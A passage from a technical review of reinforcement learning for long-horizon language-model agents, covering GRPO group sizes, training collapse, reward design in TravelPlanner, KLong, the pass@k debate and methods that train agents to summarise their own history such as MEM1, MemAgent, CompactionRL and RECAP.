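$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If one of eight attempts succeeds and the rest get no reward, the success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has about −0.14. The trainer needs only one large model in memory and can reuse a batch of attempts for several updates. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the fraction of a task's unit tests that pass, so an attempt that passes only some tests still provides some signal. The benchmark counts a task as complete only if all of them pass.

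The trained agent beat an agent built on OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, by nine percentage points. According to the LOOP paper, it learned to consult the applications' documentation, make fewer unwarranted assumptions, make things up less often and recover from setbacks. Unlike o1, a general-purpose model, it had practised in AppWorld, so the result shows what practice can do for a smaller model in one environment, but not that the smaller model became the better agent in general.

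LOOP's training left out the hardest tasks, because including them made results worse. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that the tasks were fine and the groups were too small. With an all-or-nothing reward and a success probability of $p$ per attempt, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts has the mixed results GRPO needs is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, this gives 34% with groups of eight and 81% with groups of 32. Larger groups require proportionally more attempts, but they make hard tasks usable for training. Hard tasks matter more as training continues, because the agent eventually solves the easy ones every time and learns nothing more from them.

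Pu and colleagues kept the hardest tasks, rewarded only complete success, and trained Qwen3-14B without an imitation phase. The trained model completed 86.9% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, more than 50 points above the untrained model, and led the public leaderboard in February 2026. They gave the agent a larger interaction budget at test time, so training may not account for the whole score. Training Qwen3.5-9B with the same design principles raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 points. These results are good evidence that a single reward at the end can be enough to train agents on tasks of dozens of steps, at least when the untrained model occasionally succeeds.

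### Collapse during training

*RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on several small environments and found that performance on Bandit (choosing between options with uncertain payoffs) and Sokoban rose early and then collapsed. On those two tasks, PPO reached higher scores than GRPO and collapsed later. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, perhaps because PPO's critic has trouble estimating the value of a position there. Both methods worked on WebShop, where the model started with fairly high rewards and could use its existing knowledge of language.

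The failed runs shared a pattern that *RAGEN* calls the "Echo Trap", in which the model reused the same memorised lines of reasoning and its attempts lost their variety. Pu and colleagues describe a similar process in AppWorld. An interactive environment offers a limited number of tasks, so the trainer has to revisit them, and each pass makes the already rewarded patterns more likely. The attempts in a group become more alike, so fewer groups contain both successes and failures, just when the agent has already mastered most of the easy tasks.

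Their remedy includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and they make only one update per batch of attempts. It's unclear how widely the penalty is needed. A study of travel planning, described below, removed it to encourage exploration and still got large gains from five passes over 1,000 tasks.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) instead changes the length of the attempts to keep training stable. Its method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit on interactions and raises it in stages. Early attempts therefore take little compute and contain few actions to assign credit to. Once the agent can do something useful within the limit, raising the limit gives it room to explore. The paper reports consistent gains across a range of environments and results that match or exceed those of commercial models. It also argues that longer interaction encourages planning and reflection.

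Pu and colleagues are wary of short limits because such limits cut off long attempts, including those in which an agent makes a mistake and recovers from it. Developers who never raise the limit may mistake its effect for a limitation of reinforcement learning. ScalingInter-RL avoids making the problem permanent by raising the limit during training, though its early stages still favour agents that finish quickly.

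### Five design choices in travel planning

TravelPlanner is the most direct test of planning. The agent looks up transport, accommodation and other information in a local database and writes an itinerary. A program then checks the itinerary against the user's requirements, such as a budget, and against common-sense rules, such as not inventing hotels. A good itinerary has to satisfy all of these.

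Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used this environment to vary the reward, the model size, the training data, the algorithm and the reliability of the tools, one at a time. They started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes, trained them to imitate 1,198 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and then ran reinforcement learning, by default with 1,000 tasks and groups of eight. They compared four rewards:

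- **Success only** gives credit only if the plan satisfies every constraint.
- **Categories** adds credit for satisfying all the common-sense rules, or all the user's requirements.
- **All checks** adds further credit for the share of individual checks that the plan passes.
- **Staged** starts with the all-checks reward and moves to success only.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test tasks on which the plan satisfied every constraint.

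| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Success only | Categories | All checks | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 33.8 | 30.1 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| 3B | 0.0 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| 7B | 0.1 | 19.7 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

Reinforcement learning roughly tripled the 7B model's success rate and raised the 1.5B model's about fivefold. The agents got better at combining constraints. The 7B model met all of the user's requirements in 31.3% of its plans after imitation and in 66.5% after training with the all-checks reward.

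Because a success-only reward is not the best at any model size, Wu and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient. The table supports a weaker claim, since the success-only reward trails the best one by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points, and the sampling error on such a difference is about two points with 1,000 test tasks. This weaker claim is close to the view of Pu and colleagues that a final reward can suffice. The advantage of the staged reward for small models is equally uncertain. *Planner-R1* (2025), which also trained agents on TravelPlanner, found no measurable benefit from a curriculum alone, though more detailed rewards did help.

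Imitating a fairly small set of examples was also enough to get reinforcement learning started. The untrained models almost never produced a fully correct plan, so rewarding only success would have given them almost nothing to learn from. After imitation, the 1.5B model succeeded 6.9% of the time. At that rate, about 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if all tasks were equally hard.

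The choice of training tasks affected success more than the choice of reward did. With the 3B model and the staged reward, going from 100 to 1,000 tasks raised success from 37.5% to 49.9%, and doubling that to 2,000 added less than a percentage point. Training on only hard tasks gave 25.9% success, only easy tasks 45.3%, and a mixture 49.9%. The poor result with hard tasks fits the account of Pu and colleagues, since groups of eight would often contain no success. Wu and colleagues did not test whether larger groups would have fixed it.

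They also tried two algorithms designed to improve exploration. DAPO discards groups whose attempts all get the same reward, while ARPO starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain. Both raised the 1.5B model's success rate from 30.1% to around 37%, but at 7B plain GRPO reached 62.8% and the other two about 58% each. ARPO also used almost 50% more computing time at that size.

In the last experiment, some tool calls returned an error during training. The 3B model tolerated failure rates of up to 5% but got noticeably worse at 10%. The tests had no such errors, so the experiment measures how much faulty tools disrupt training, not whether the agent learned to deal with failures.

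Training that improved travel planning sometimes made the model worse at answering factual questions, a task that also involves searching for information. Across seven sets of these questions, the 7B model averaged 41.9% after imitation but only 36.7% after training with the all-checks reward, which had given the best travel plans. With the categories reward, it scored 42.9%.

These results all come from one simulated environment and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were of moderate length, with an average of 9.2 tool calls in the trajectories used for imitation.

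### Imitation and reinforcement on tasks that take hours

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent on much longer tasks, in which it reproduces machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, without access to the original code. A full attempt can take around 12 hours. A judge model then scores the result against a rubric, a detailed list of what the reproduction should contain. The main test, PaperBench, contains 20 papers.

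The agent first learned to imitate thousands of trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These were too long for its context window, so Liu and colleagues split them into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper, followed by a later stretch of work. This trained the agent to continue a long project while seeing only its beginning and some recent history.

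Reinforcement learning came next, in three stages with time limits of two, four and six hours per attempt. The judge scored whatever code existed when time ran out. A rubric can give partial credit, so even unfinished attempts provide a training signal. The trainer split these attempts into pieces too, and compared each piece's score with the average over all pieces from attempts at the same task.

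| Stage of training | PaperBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General training on agent tasks | 38.63 | |
| Imitation of Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55.92 | +17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.29 | +1.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.65 | +1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.59 | +3.94 |

About 72% of KLong's improvement came from imitating the stronger model and 28% from reinforcement learning. Its final score is still below Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 69.75. The proportions were nearly reversed in the travel-planning study, where the 7B model gained 19.6 points from imitation and another 43.1 from reinforcement learning with the best reward. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the imitation phase small to leave room for exploration. The shares therefore depend on how much of each kind of training a developer does and in what order, and KLong's 28%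 isn't an estimate of what reinforcement learning would achieve alone.

Liu and colleagues attribute the growing gains to the longer time limits. But each stage also adds training, so the gains could be partly or entirely due to more practice. A run that kept the two-hour limit for the same total training would have helped separate the two effects.

KLong also provides evidence on whether training stops agents from giving up early. Imitation increased the average attempt from 115 steps to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Most of the agent's persistence therefore appeared before reinforcement learning began, although the number of steps rose further during it. The harness also contributed, because early in an attempt it disables the tool for ending the task. Liu and colleagues offer case studies of more complex behaviour, such as refining code after running an experiment. These illustrate what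 the agent can do, but not how much more often it does so after training.

They also tested whether the skill the agent gained from reinforcement learning carries over to other work. The agent solved more tasks than the imitation-only model on three benchmarks: 314 versus 304 of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, 8 versus 7 of 48 in Terminal-Bench Hard, and 23 versus 15 of 300 security tasks in SEC-bench. None of these gains is clearly larger than sampling error. On 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, the final model reached at least the median human result in six instead of five, and won two medals instead of one. These results are weak evidence for a general ability to do long tasks.

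### New abilities or more reliable ones

An agent whose success rate rises from 30% to 60% after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now consistently solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the original model limits what training can achieve, and developers would do better to improve that model first.

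Researchers try to distinguish these cases by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should do better at $k = 1$, but the original model should catch up as $k$ grows. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, mainly for mathematical reasoning. According to the summary in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), trained models often beat the original models on a single attempt but did no better, or even worse, when both had many attempts.

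Zhai and colleagues argue that agents are different because an agent can use the result of one search to decide on the next, which no number of attempts at a single search can replace. For example, an agent has to find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. They trained one model with GRPO on 200 questions, half of which required chains of searches like this, and trained another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each model then got 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of this kind, with up to five searches per attempt.

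| Model | Success on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81 |
| Imitation | | 73 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the original never solved and failed on one that the original did solve. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, but there are several reasons for caution:

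- If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematical problems, where nothing should have changed, the model gained three and lost three.
- A question that the original model solves once in 100 attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64. "Never solved" may therefore just mean "rarely solved".
- Questions that needed two independent searches also gave five gains and one loss, so these counts don't support the claim that chained searches are special.
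- Training didn't improve success on a single attempt, which is what the reward directly encourages. The trained model did use a slightly wider range of search sequences, 45.5 per question on average compared with 40.1, and more variety alone could help it find an occasional correct answer.

The contrast with imitation is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model never solved, while the imitating model solved only one that the other never did. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The imitating model used just 14.7 different search sequences per question. In this experiment at least, copying expert solutions narrowed what the model tried, while reinforcement learning did not.

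OpenForgeRL gives mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning teaches an agent new tasks or makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do. On ClawEval, a set of everyday tasks, training raised the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeeded from 21.7% to 31.7%, but raised the share with at least one success only from 52.1% to 55.9%, so the agent mostly became more reliable. In the Codex harness, however, the share with at least one success rose from 35.4% to 51.5%. This could mean the agent learned new tasks, but three attempts are too few to show that it could not do them before. If training raised the chance of success on a task from 5% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would rise from 14% to 49%.

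Part of what the agent learned there was probably how to use the harness. Codex doesn't easily accept new tools, so the agent had to learn about them from instruction files. An agent that did all its training, including imitation, in a simpler harness scored 16.8% in Codex on a single attempt, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. An agent that had also trained in Codex and one other harness scored 32.5%.

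The dispute is also partly about definitions. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it could solve nearly anything. In practice, the boundary depends on how many attempts a researcher runs. Zhai and colleagues explain the gains by saying that training shifts probability towards strategies the original model already had, which is close to what the other side claims.

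On long tasks, it is even harder to tell whether training gave the model a new ability or made it more reliable. If an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right, raising its reliability from 90% to 99% per step raises its success rate from about one in 38,000 to 37%. In a test with 64 attempts, this would almost certainly look like a new ability, even though the original model already got each step right nine times out of ten. That description suits someone who only wants the task done, but for someone studying what training changed, the improvement is in reliability.

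The repeated-sampling results above come mostly from mathematical problems and questions that need only a couple of searches, where this effect is small. Pu and colleagues claim that their training expanded what the original model could do in AppWorld, where an attempt takes dozens of steps, but greater reliability on each step could produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by starting the original model from intermediate points in successful attempts and checking whether it can take the next step. If it usually can, training has mainly taught the agent to string together steps it could already take.

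## Experiments that train agents to summarise their own history

Several experiments use reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise its own history. The summary stays in the prompt, so the model sees it at every step. The experiments differ in how often the agent has to summarise, how much it has to discard, and whether the summary gets its own reward.

### A state rewritten at every turn

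Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, trained an agent that keeps almost none of its history after each turn. The model writes an "internal state", which combines a summary of what it has found with reasoning about what to do next. It then issues a search query or gives its answer. When the search results arrive, the model writes a new state based on the old state, the query and the results, and the harness deletes the old material. Apart from the task, the prompt never contains more than two states, two queries and one set of results. The harness also adds the number of remaining turns to the prompt, because an agent without a history has trouble judging when to stop.

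Questions in most public sets take only about two searches each to answer, so Zhou and colleagues joined several questions into one task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on tasks of two questions, rewarded only exact answers, and tested it on tasks of up to 16 questions. The table gives the average number of questions answered exactly, and the peak number of tokens in use on the longest tasks.

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens, 16 questions |
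|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full history | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| Qwen2.5-7B in MEM1's harness, untrained | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 3,840 |
| MEM1 (7B, trained) | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1,040 |

On the longest tasks, which had 16 questions, the harness alone raised the 7B model from 0.17 to 0.40 correct answers, and the trained model, MEM1, reached 1.97. Because training also taught the model to search and answer, the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better memory. MEM1 still answered only about an eighth of the questions correctly, and barely more in total than when there were eight. The limit of 20 turns may explain part of this, since an agent that needs two searches per question could finish only about ten questions.

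Even the full-history agents in these experiments peaked below 5,000 tokens, which any current model can hold, so MEM1 relied on its notes because the harness forced it to, not because the context window was full. The harness can lower the score of a model that wasn't trained to use it. In the simulated shop WebShop, GPT-4o's average score fell from 25.5 with its full history to 13.8 in MEM1's harness, while a MEM1 agent trained in the shop scored 70.9.

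### Reading a document in pieces

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to documents far too long for the model's context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. After each piece, it replaces the old memory with a new one. Once it has read everything, it answers from the question and the memory alone. Training compares the reward for the final answer with the average reward of its group, and gives the resulting advantage to every memory update that led to the answer.

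The model trained on documents of about 60,000 tokens, which take roughly 12 memory updates, but it still worked on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700. The 7B version answered 81.3% of questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 71.9% at 3.5 million. If the loss is spread evenly, each update reduced the number of correct answers by about 0.02%, which is the sort of per-step reliability that long tasks require. All the scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each length was tested with only 128 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain by several points.

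When an agent acts, its memory influences what it does next and therefore what it sees next. If it forgets that it has already tried a fix, it may try it again, which lengthens the history. In MemAgent, by contrast, what the model writes does not affect which piece of text it reads next. The model also knows the question from the start, so it can recognise much of the relevant material as it reads, although a fact may become relevant only in light of a later one.

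These simplifications make MemAgent a cleaner test of memory than MEM1, because until the final answer the model only has to decide what to keep. They also make it weaker evidence about agents. Reading is harder in one respect, though, because MemAgent can't go back to earlier text the way a coding agent can reopen a file it has forgotten.

### Summaries of longer stretches of work

Coding agents can't easily reduce their history to a paragraph after every command, because they often need the exact text of recent output. Researchers have therefore trained agents that work normally for a long time and then replace all of that history with a summary. Lu and colleagues did this in 2025 with SUPO, which trains actions and summaries together from the final task reward. It compares attempts in groups, as GRPO does, and gives every part of an attempt the same advantage.

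Context folding, which Sun and colleagues introduced in the same year, divides the history by subtask. The agent opens a side branch to work on a subtask, and the main thread receives only a short summary of the outcome, so it stays small. Folding also lets the model partly decide where one stretch of work ends and the next begins, which most methods leave to the harness.

### CompactionRL step by step

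Li, Hou and colleagues developed SUPO's approach further in *CompactionRL*, using a critic in place of group comparisons. An attempt at a coding task goes as follows:

1. The agent works normally until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context budget remain.
2. The harness adds a fixed instruction to the history, and the same model writes a summary. The instruction asks for the original request, the files examined or changed, the errors encountered, the pending work and the next step, among other things.
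3. The harness builds a new prompt from the general instructions, the summary and the last two rounds of action and observation. The agent then continues, and may go through up to three compactions.
4. When the attempt ends, the result determines a single reward, which goes to every segment, whether it contains actions or a summary.
5. The trainer calculates the advantages within each segment and then adjusts them for the segment's distance from the end.

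The adjustment in the last step is

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

where $A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ calculated within segment $s$ alone, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. Li, Hou and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the length of the response. With $l = 20{,}000$, for example, a summary followed by 15,000 of the model's own tokens would keep about 61% of its local advantage.

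The experiments trained two models, GLM-4.7-Flash with 30 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion. The larger model first learned to imitate trajectories from GLM-4.7 and then made about 11,000 attempts at 1,405 tasks, which took 23 hours on 64 processors. The table shows success rates in percent on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal. Every agent in the table could use compaction during the test.

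| Training | SWE-bench, 30B | SWE-bench, 106B | Terminal-Bench, 30B | Terminal-Bench, 106B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 62.5 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries left out of the loss | 54.5 | 64.5 | 12.4 | 21.7 |
| Full CompactionRL | 56.0 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 26.2 |

The full method raised success by 5.5 and 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and by 6.7 and 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction helped the larger model but left the smaller one slightly worse at working from summaries than before training.

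The third row of the table is the most relevant to the dispute over memory. Those agents trained on compacted histories, but the reward was not used to train their summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, they achieved just over 70% of the full method's gain at both model sizes. Most of the improvement there could therefore come from learning to act on a summary, or from better coding in general. On Terminal-Bench, they achieved almost none of the gain, which appeared only when the reward also trained the summaries.

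Training the summaries added 1.5 and 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, or three to four problems out of 200, and 7.8 and 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, or about seven and four tasks out of 89. Each score is an average of three test runs. The reported standard deviations, which are as high as 2.8 points, measure variation between repeated tests of one trained model, not between training runs. Because all four differences favour training the summaries, the effect is probably real, but its size is much less certain, as is the apparent difference between the benchmarks.

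The details of the algorithm mattered about as much as the summary training. Without the adjustment for distance, the larger model scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.5% on Terminal-Bench. When the trainer averaged the loss by segment instead of by token, the scores were 60.0% and 21.3%, no better than before reinforcement learning. This result favours weighting every token equally, a question theory alone did not settle. Li, Hou and colleagues' own implementation of SUPO scored 61.8% and 21.3%.

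### What happens without compaction

Li, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the gains do not consistently carry over to runs in a single context window. When they switched compaction off and kept the 80,000-token limit, the trained 106B model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 57.8% before reinforcement learning. In a 160,000-token window without compaction, it solved 61.8%, compared with 59.5% before reinforcement learning.

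This is a practical drawback, but it also helps to show what the model learned. Training added 6.6 points with compaction but only 2.3 in the longer window without it. If training had mainly improved the model's programming, both scores should have risen by a similar amount. About two-thirds of the gain therefore seems specific to writing summaries and working from them. Part of the difference may also arise because the trained model wrote more reasoning per turn, which would fill a single window sooner.

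### RECAP: comparing behaviour before and after a summary

In *RECAP*, Jiang and colleagues supplement the task reward with one for summaries that leave the agent's later behaviour unchanged.

Let $h$ be the history, $m$ the summary and $\tilde{h}$ the shortened context that contains $m$. After the compaction, the agent works from $\tilde{h}$ until the next compaction or the end of the task. For each token it writes, the trainer calculates two probability distributions over what the token could have been, one given $\tilde{h}$ and one given $h$. In both cases the model also sees $s_j$, everything that has happened since the compaction. The distortion caused by the summary is the total difference between these distributions:

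$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_x p(x)\log\big(p(x)/q(x)\big)$, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose that with the summary the model would open file A with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.1, while with the full history it would open each with probability 0.5. The divergence is then $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. A summary that preserved the reasons for considering file B would lower the divergence.

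Training maximises the expected value of $-D(m)$. The expectation is a sum over possible summaries, in which each summary's probability multiplies its score. Both the probability and the score depend on the model's weights, so the product rule gives a gradient with two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[-D(m)] = \mathbb{E}\big[-D(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla_\theta D(m)\big]$$

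The first part is REINFORCE with $-D(m)$ as the reward, and makes low-distortion summaries more probable. The second part changes how the model acts once it has the summary. The trainer holds the full-history distribution fixed and uses it as a teacher, so each token $a$ gets the advantage

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h, s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde{h}, s)}$$

In the example, opening file B would get $\log(0.5/0.1) \approx +1.61$, and opening file A would get $\log(0.5/0.9) \approx -0.59$. The trainer adds both signals, with a small weight, to the ordinary advantage from the task reward.

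The method needs no extra attempts, because the trainer can calculate the distortion from attempts the agent has already made. But to act as the teacher, the model must process the old history and the new work together, which takes a longer context window than the agent uses. The method also measures distortion against the full history, so a summary that improved on that history, for instance by dropping a misleading dead end, would count as a distortion. The task reward has to correct for that.

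Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, which require searching a collection of documents, and on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four test runs.

| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32K with compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Task reward only | 32K with compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
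| RECAP | 32K with compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| None | 128K without compaction | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Task reward only | 128K without compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the task reward alone. The SWE-bench result is more convincing because it corresponds to more than 20 problems, compared with about seven questions on BrowseComp-Plus. The table also shows that the task reward can help much less when an agent has to summarise. On SWE-bench Verified, it added 5.7 points in the 128K window but only one point with compaction.

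Jiang and colleagues then tried each part of the distortion signal separately. Rewarding only the summaries changed scores by −1.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and +1.1 on SWE-bench Verified. Training only the later actions changed them by +2.1 and +0.3. These changes are all small enough to be noise, but the two signals together raised scores by more than four points on each test. Apparently the model benefits most when it learns to write summaries and use them at the same time. If so, it may be impossible to say exactly how much of the gain comes from better memory and how much from better action.

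### Rewarding memory during the task

*MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the content of each memory according to how well it supports the correct answer. As in MEM1, the agent rewrites its memory at every step and sees only the latest step. The trainer calculates the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer given the memory, then subtracts the probability given the earlier part of the attempt. The subtraction makes memories from different stages somewhat more comparable. The trainer normalises the result within the group and adds it to the advantage of the memory's tokens, while all other tokens get only the advantage from the final outcome.

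Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained a second agent with GRPO in the same environment but let it keep its full history, a comparison that MEM1 lacks. Both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B and first imitated about 10,000 trajectories from GPT-4.1, with the memories removed for the full-history agent. On tasks with two questions, MemPO's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 56.5, and the full-history agent's was 54.6. On tasks with ten questions, the scores were 24.2 and 11.0. Averaged over all task lengths, MemPO used about a quarter as many tokens. For this model, a short memory helped most on tasks much longer than those it had trained on.

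MemPO's reward requires a known answer that is short enough to score, which suits factual questions. A software bug can have many correct fixes, so the probability of one particular fix is a poor measure of how good a memory is.

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a reward that needs no answer. Their method, MMPO, asks the model after each memory update how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing. It then measures the entropy of the reply, which is high when the model is unsure which words to write. With $H(m_k)$ as the average entropy per token after update $k$, the reward is

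$$R_k = \alpha\,\sigma\big(-H(m_k)\big) + r_{\text{final}}$$

where $r_{\text{final}}$ is the score for the final answer, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which keeps the entropy term within a fixed range. An entropy of 0.2 gives $\sigma = 0.45$ and an entropy of 1 gives 0.27, so clearer memories earn more. The trainer compares attempts at the same stage, and credits each memory with the average result of all the stages from that point on.

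Liu, Hao and colleagues added this reward to the training of both MemAgent and MEM1 without changing how either handles memory. At 3.5 million tokens, the 7B reading agent trained with the reward answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with 71.9% for MemAgent. For MEM1, correct answers on tasks with 16 questions rose from 1.97 to 2.43, and the WebShop score rose from 70.9 to 77.3. The MemAgent and MEM1 scores are identical to those in the original papers, which suggests they were taken from those papers rather than from new runs. If so, other differences in training could account for part of the gains.

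The wording of the question affected accuracy. On documents of 56,000 tokens, the 7B agent scored 80.5% without any entropy reward, 83.0% with the question about progress and missing information, and 78.2% with a request for the final answer instead. Liu, Hao and colleagues suspect that rewarding a confident answer encourages the model to commit to one before it has enough evidence. The result shows the danger of rewarding confidence even when the answer is wrong. It does not count against MemPO, which rewards confidence only in the *correct* answer.

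### Would a longer context window do instead?

Several of these experiments include comparisons that test whether training agents to summarise is still worthwhile as context windows grow. With longer windows, agents may seldom need to summarise, and the training could be wasted effort.

MemAgent's results seem to refute it, but they are poor evidence about current models. Two Qwen2.5 models made for million-token windows answered no questions correctly at 896,000 tokens, while MemAgent stayed above 74%. The Qwen2.5 models dated from early 2025, had 7 and 14 billion parameters, and had no comparable training on the task. Their failure shows that a large window isn't necessarily useful.

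CompactionRL and RECAP provide fairer comparisons, because each trained the same model with compaction and with a longer window instead, but their results differ. In CompactionRL, Li, Hou and colleagues found that the 106B model solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench problems and 22.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when trained without compaction in a 160,000-token window, and 66.4% and 26.2% when trained with compaction in an 80,000-token window. In RECAP, the 4B model solved 55.5% of the SWE-bench problems in a 128K window and only 51.1% with compaction, although the gap on BrowseComp-Plus was just one point.

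Differences in the total budget may explain the disagreement. CompactionRL's agent could fill its 80,000-token window four times, for up to 320,000 tokens of work, twice as many as the long-window agent it was compared with. RECAP's agent could fill its 32,000-token window four times, for a total of 128,000, the same as its long-window comparison. With equal budgets, keeping the full history worked at least as well as summarising it, as expected when the whole task fits in the window and the model can use what is there. Summarising did let RECAP's agent work with a context a quarter of the size.

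The objection is therefore strongest for tasks that fit comfortably in the window. Growing windows will move more tasks into that group, but an agent that works for days can still exceed any fixed limit. Training in a long window does not prepare an agent to continue past that limit. When Jiang and colleagues gave the agent they had trained at 128K a shorter window and made it summarise, its performance dropped considerably. RECAP's agent, by contrast, scored 60–63% on BrowseComp-Plus with windows from 16K to 64K.

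### How the evidence fares on the four tests

There is good evidence that training changes the memory behaviour, which is the first of the four tests set out earlier. In CompactionRL, summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when the loss included them, and shorter when it did not. However, length alone is a poor measure of quality. On BrowseComp-Plus, RECAP's summaries averaged 709 tokens and led to better results than those trained with the task reward alone, which averaged 1,146.

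Li, Hou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 problems on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries from the full method averaged 3.52, and those from the agent trained without compaction averaged 3.30 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.42). The grader had access to how each attempt continued, which may have influenced its scores. In one case, the agent trained without compaction recorded an old database failure as the current state, although a later test run had succeeded. After the compaction, it went on debugging a problem that no longer existed.

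The second test, changing what the agent has stored, has produced only modest evidence. The experiment in *CompactionRL* that swapped summarisers had a result in the expected direction, but it was small. MemAgent's design offers an indirect argument. The model answers without access to the document, so anything it uses from the text must have passed through the memory. But the questions draw on Wikipedia, so the model may be able to answer some of them without the memory. In MMPO's experiments, picking the attempt with the lowest memory entropy out of five improved accuracy without any training, but this selects whole attempts and doesn't alter a memory while holding everything else fixed.

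The third test removes the training signal for the memory behaviour, and the most direct example is CompactionRL trained without its summary loss. The full method did better in all four comparisons, so this family of methods passes the test, though the size of the effect has a wide margin of error.

Results on the fourth test, transfer, are mixed. These agents handle much longer tasks than they trained on, most clearly in MEM1 and MemAgent. Some also cope with new material. MemPO's agent trained on a local copy of Wikipedia and did about equally well with live web search, and CompactionRL's agents improved on terminal tasks after training on software problems. MemAgent's 7B model averaged 48.2% on a different collection of questions about long texts, against 34.7% for the original model, but was no better at summarising government reports. In each case the agent kept the memory procedure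 it had trained with, so the experiments give little indication of whether a model that has learned to summarise in one harness would do it well in another.

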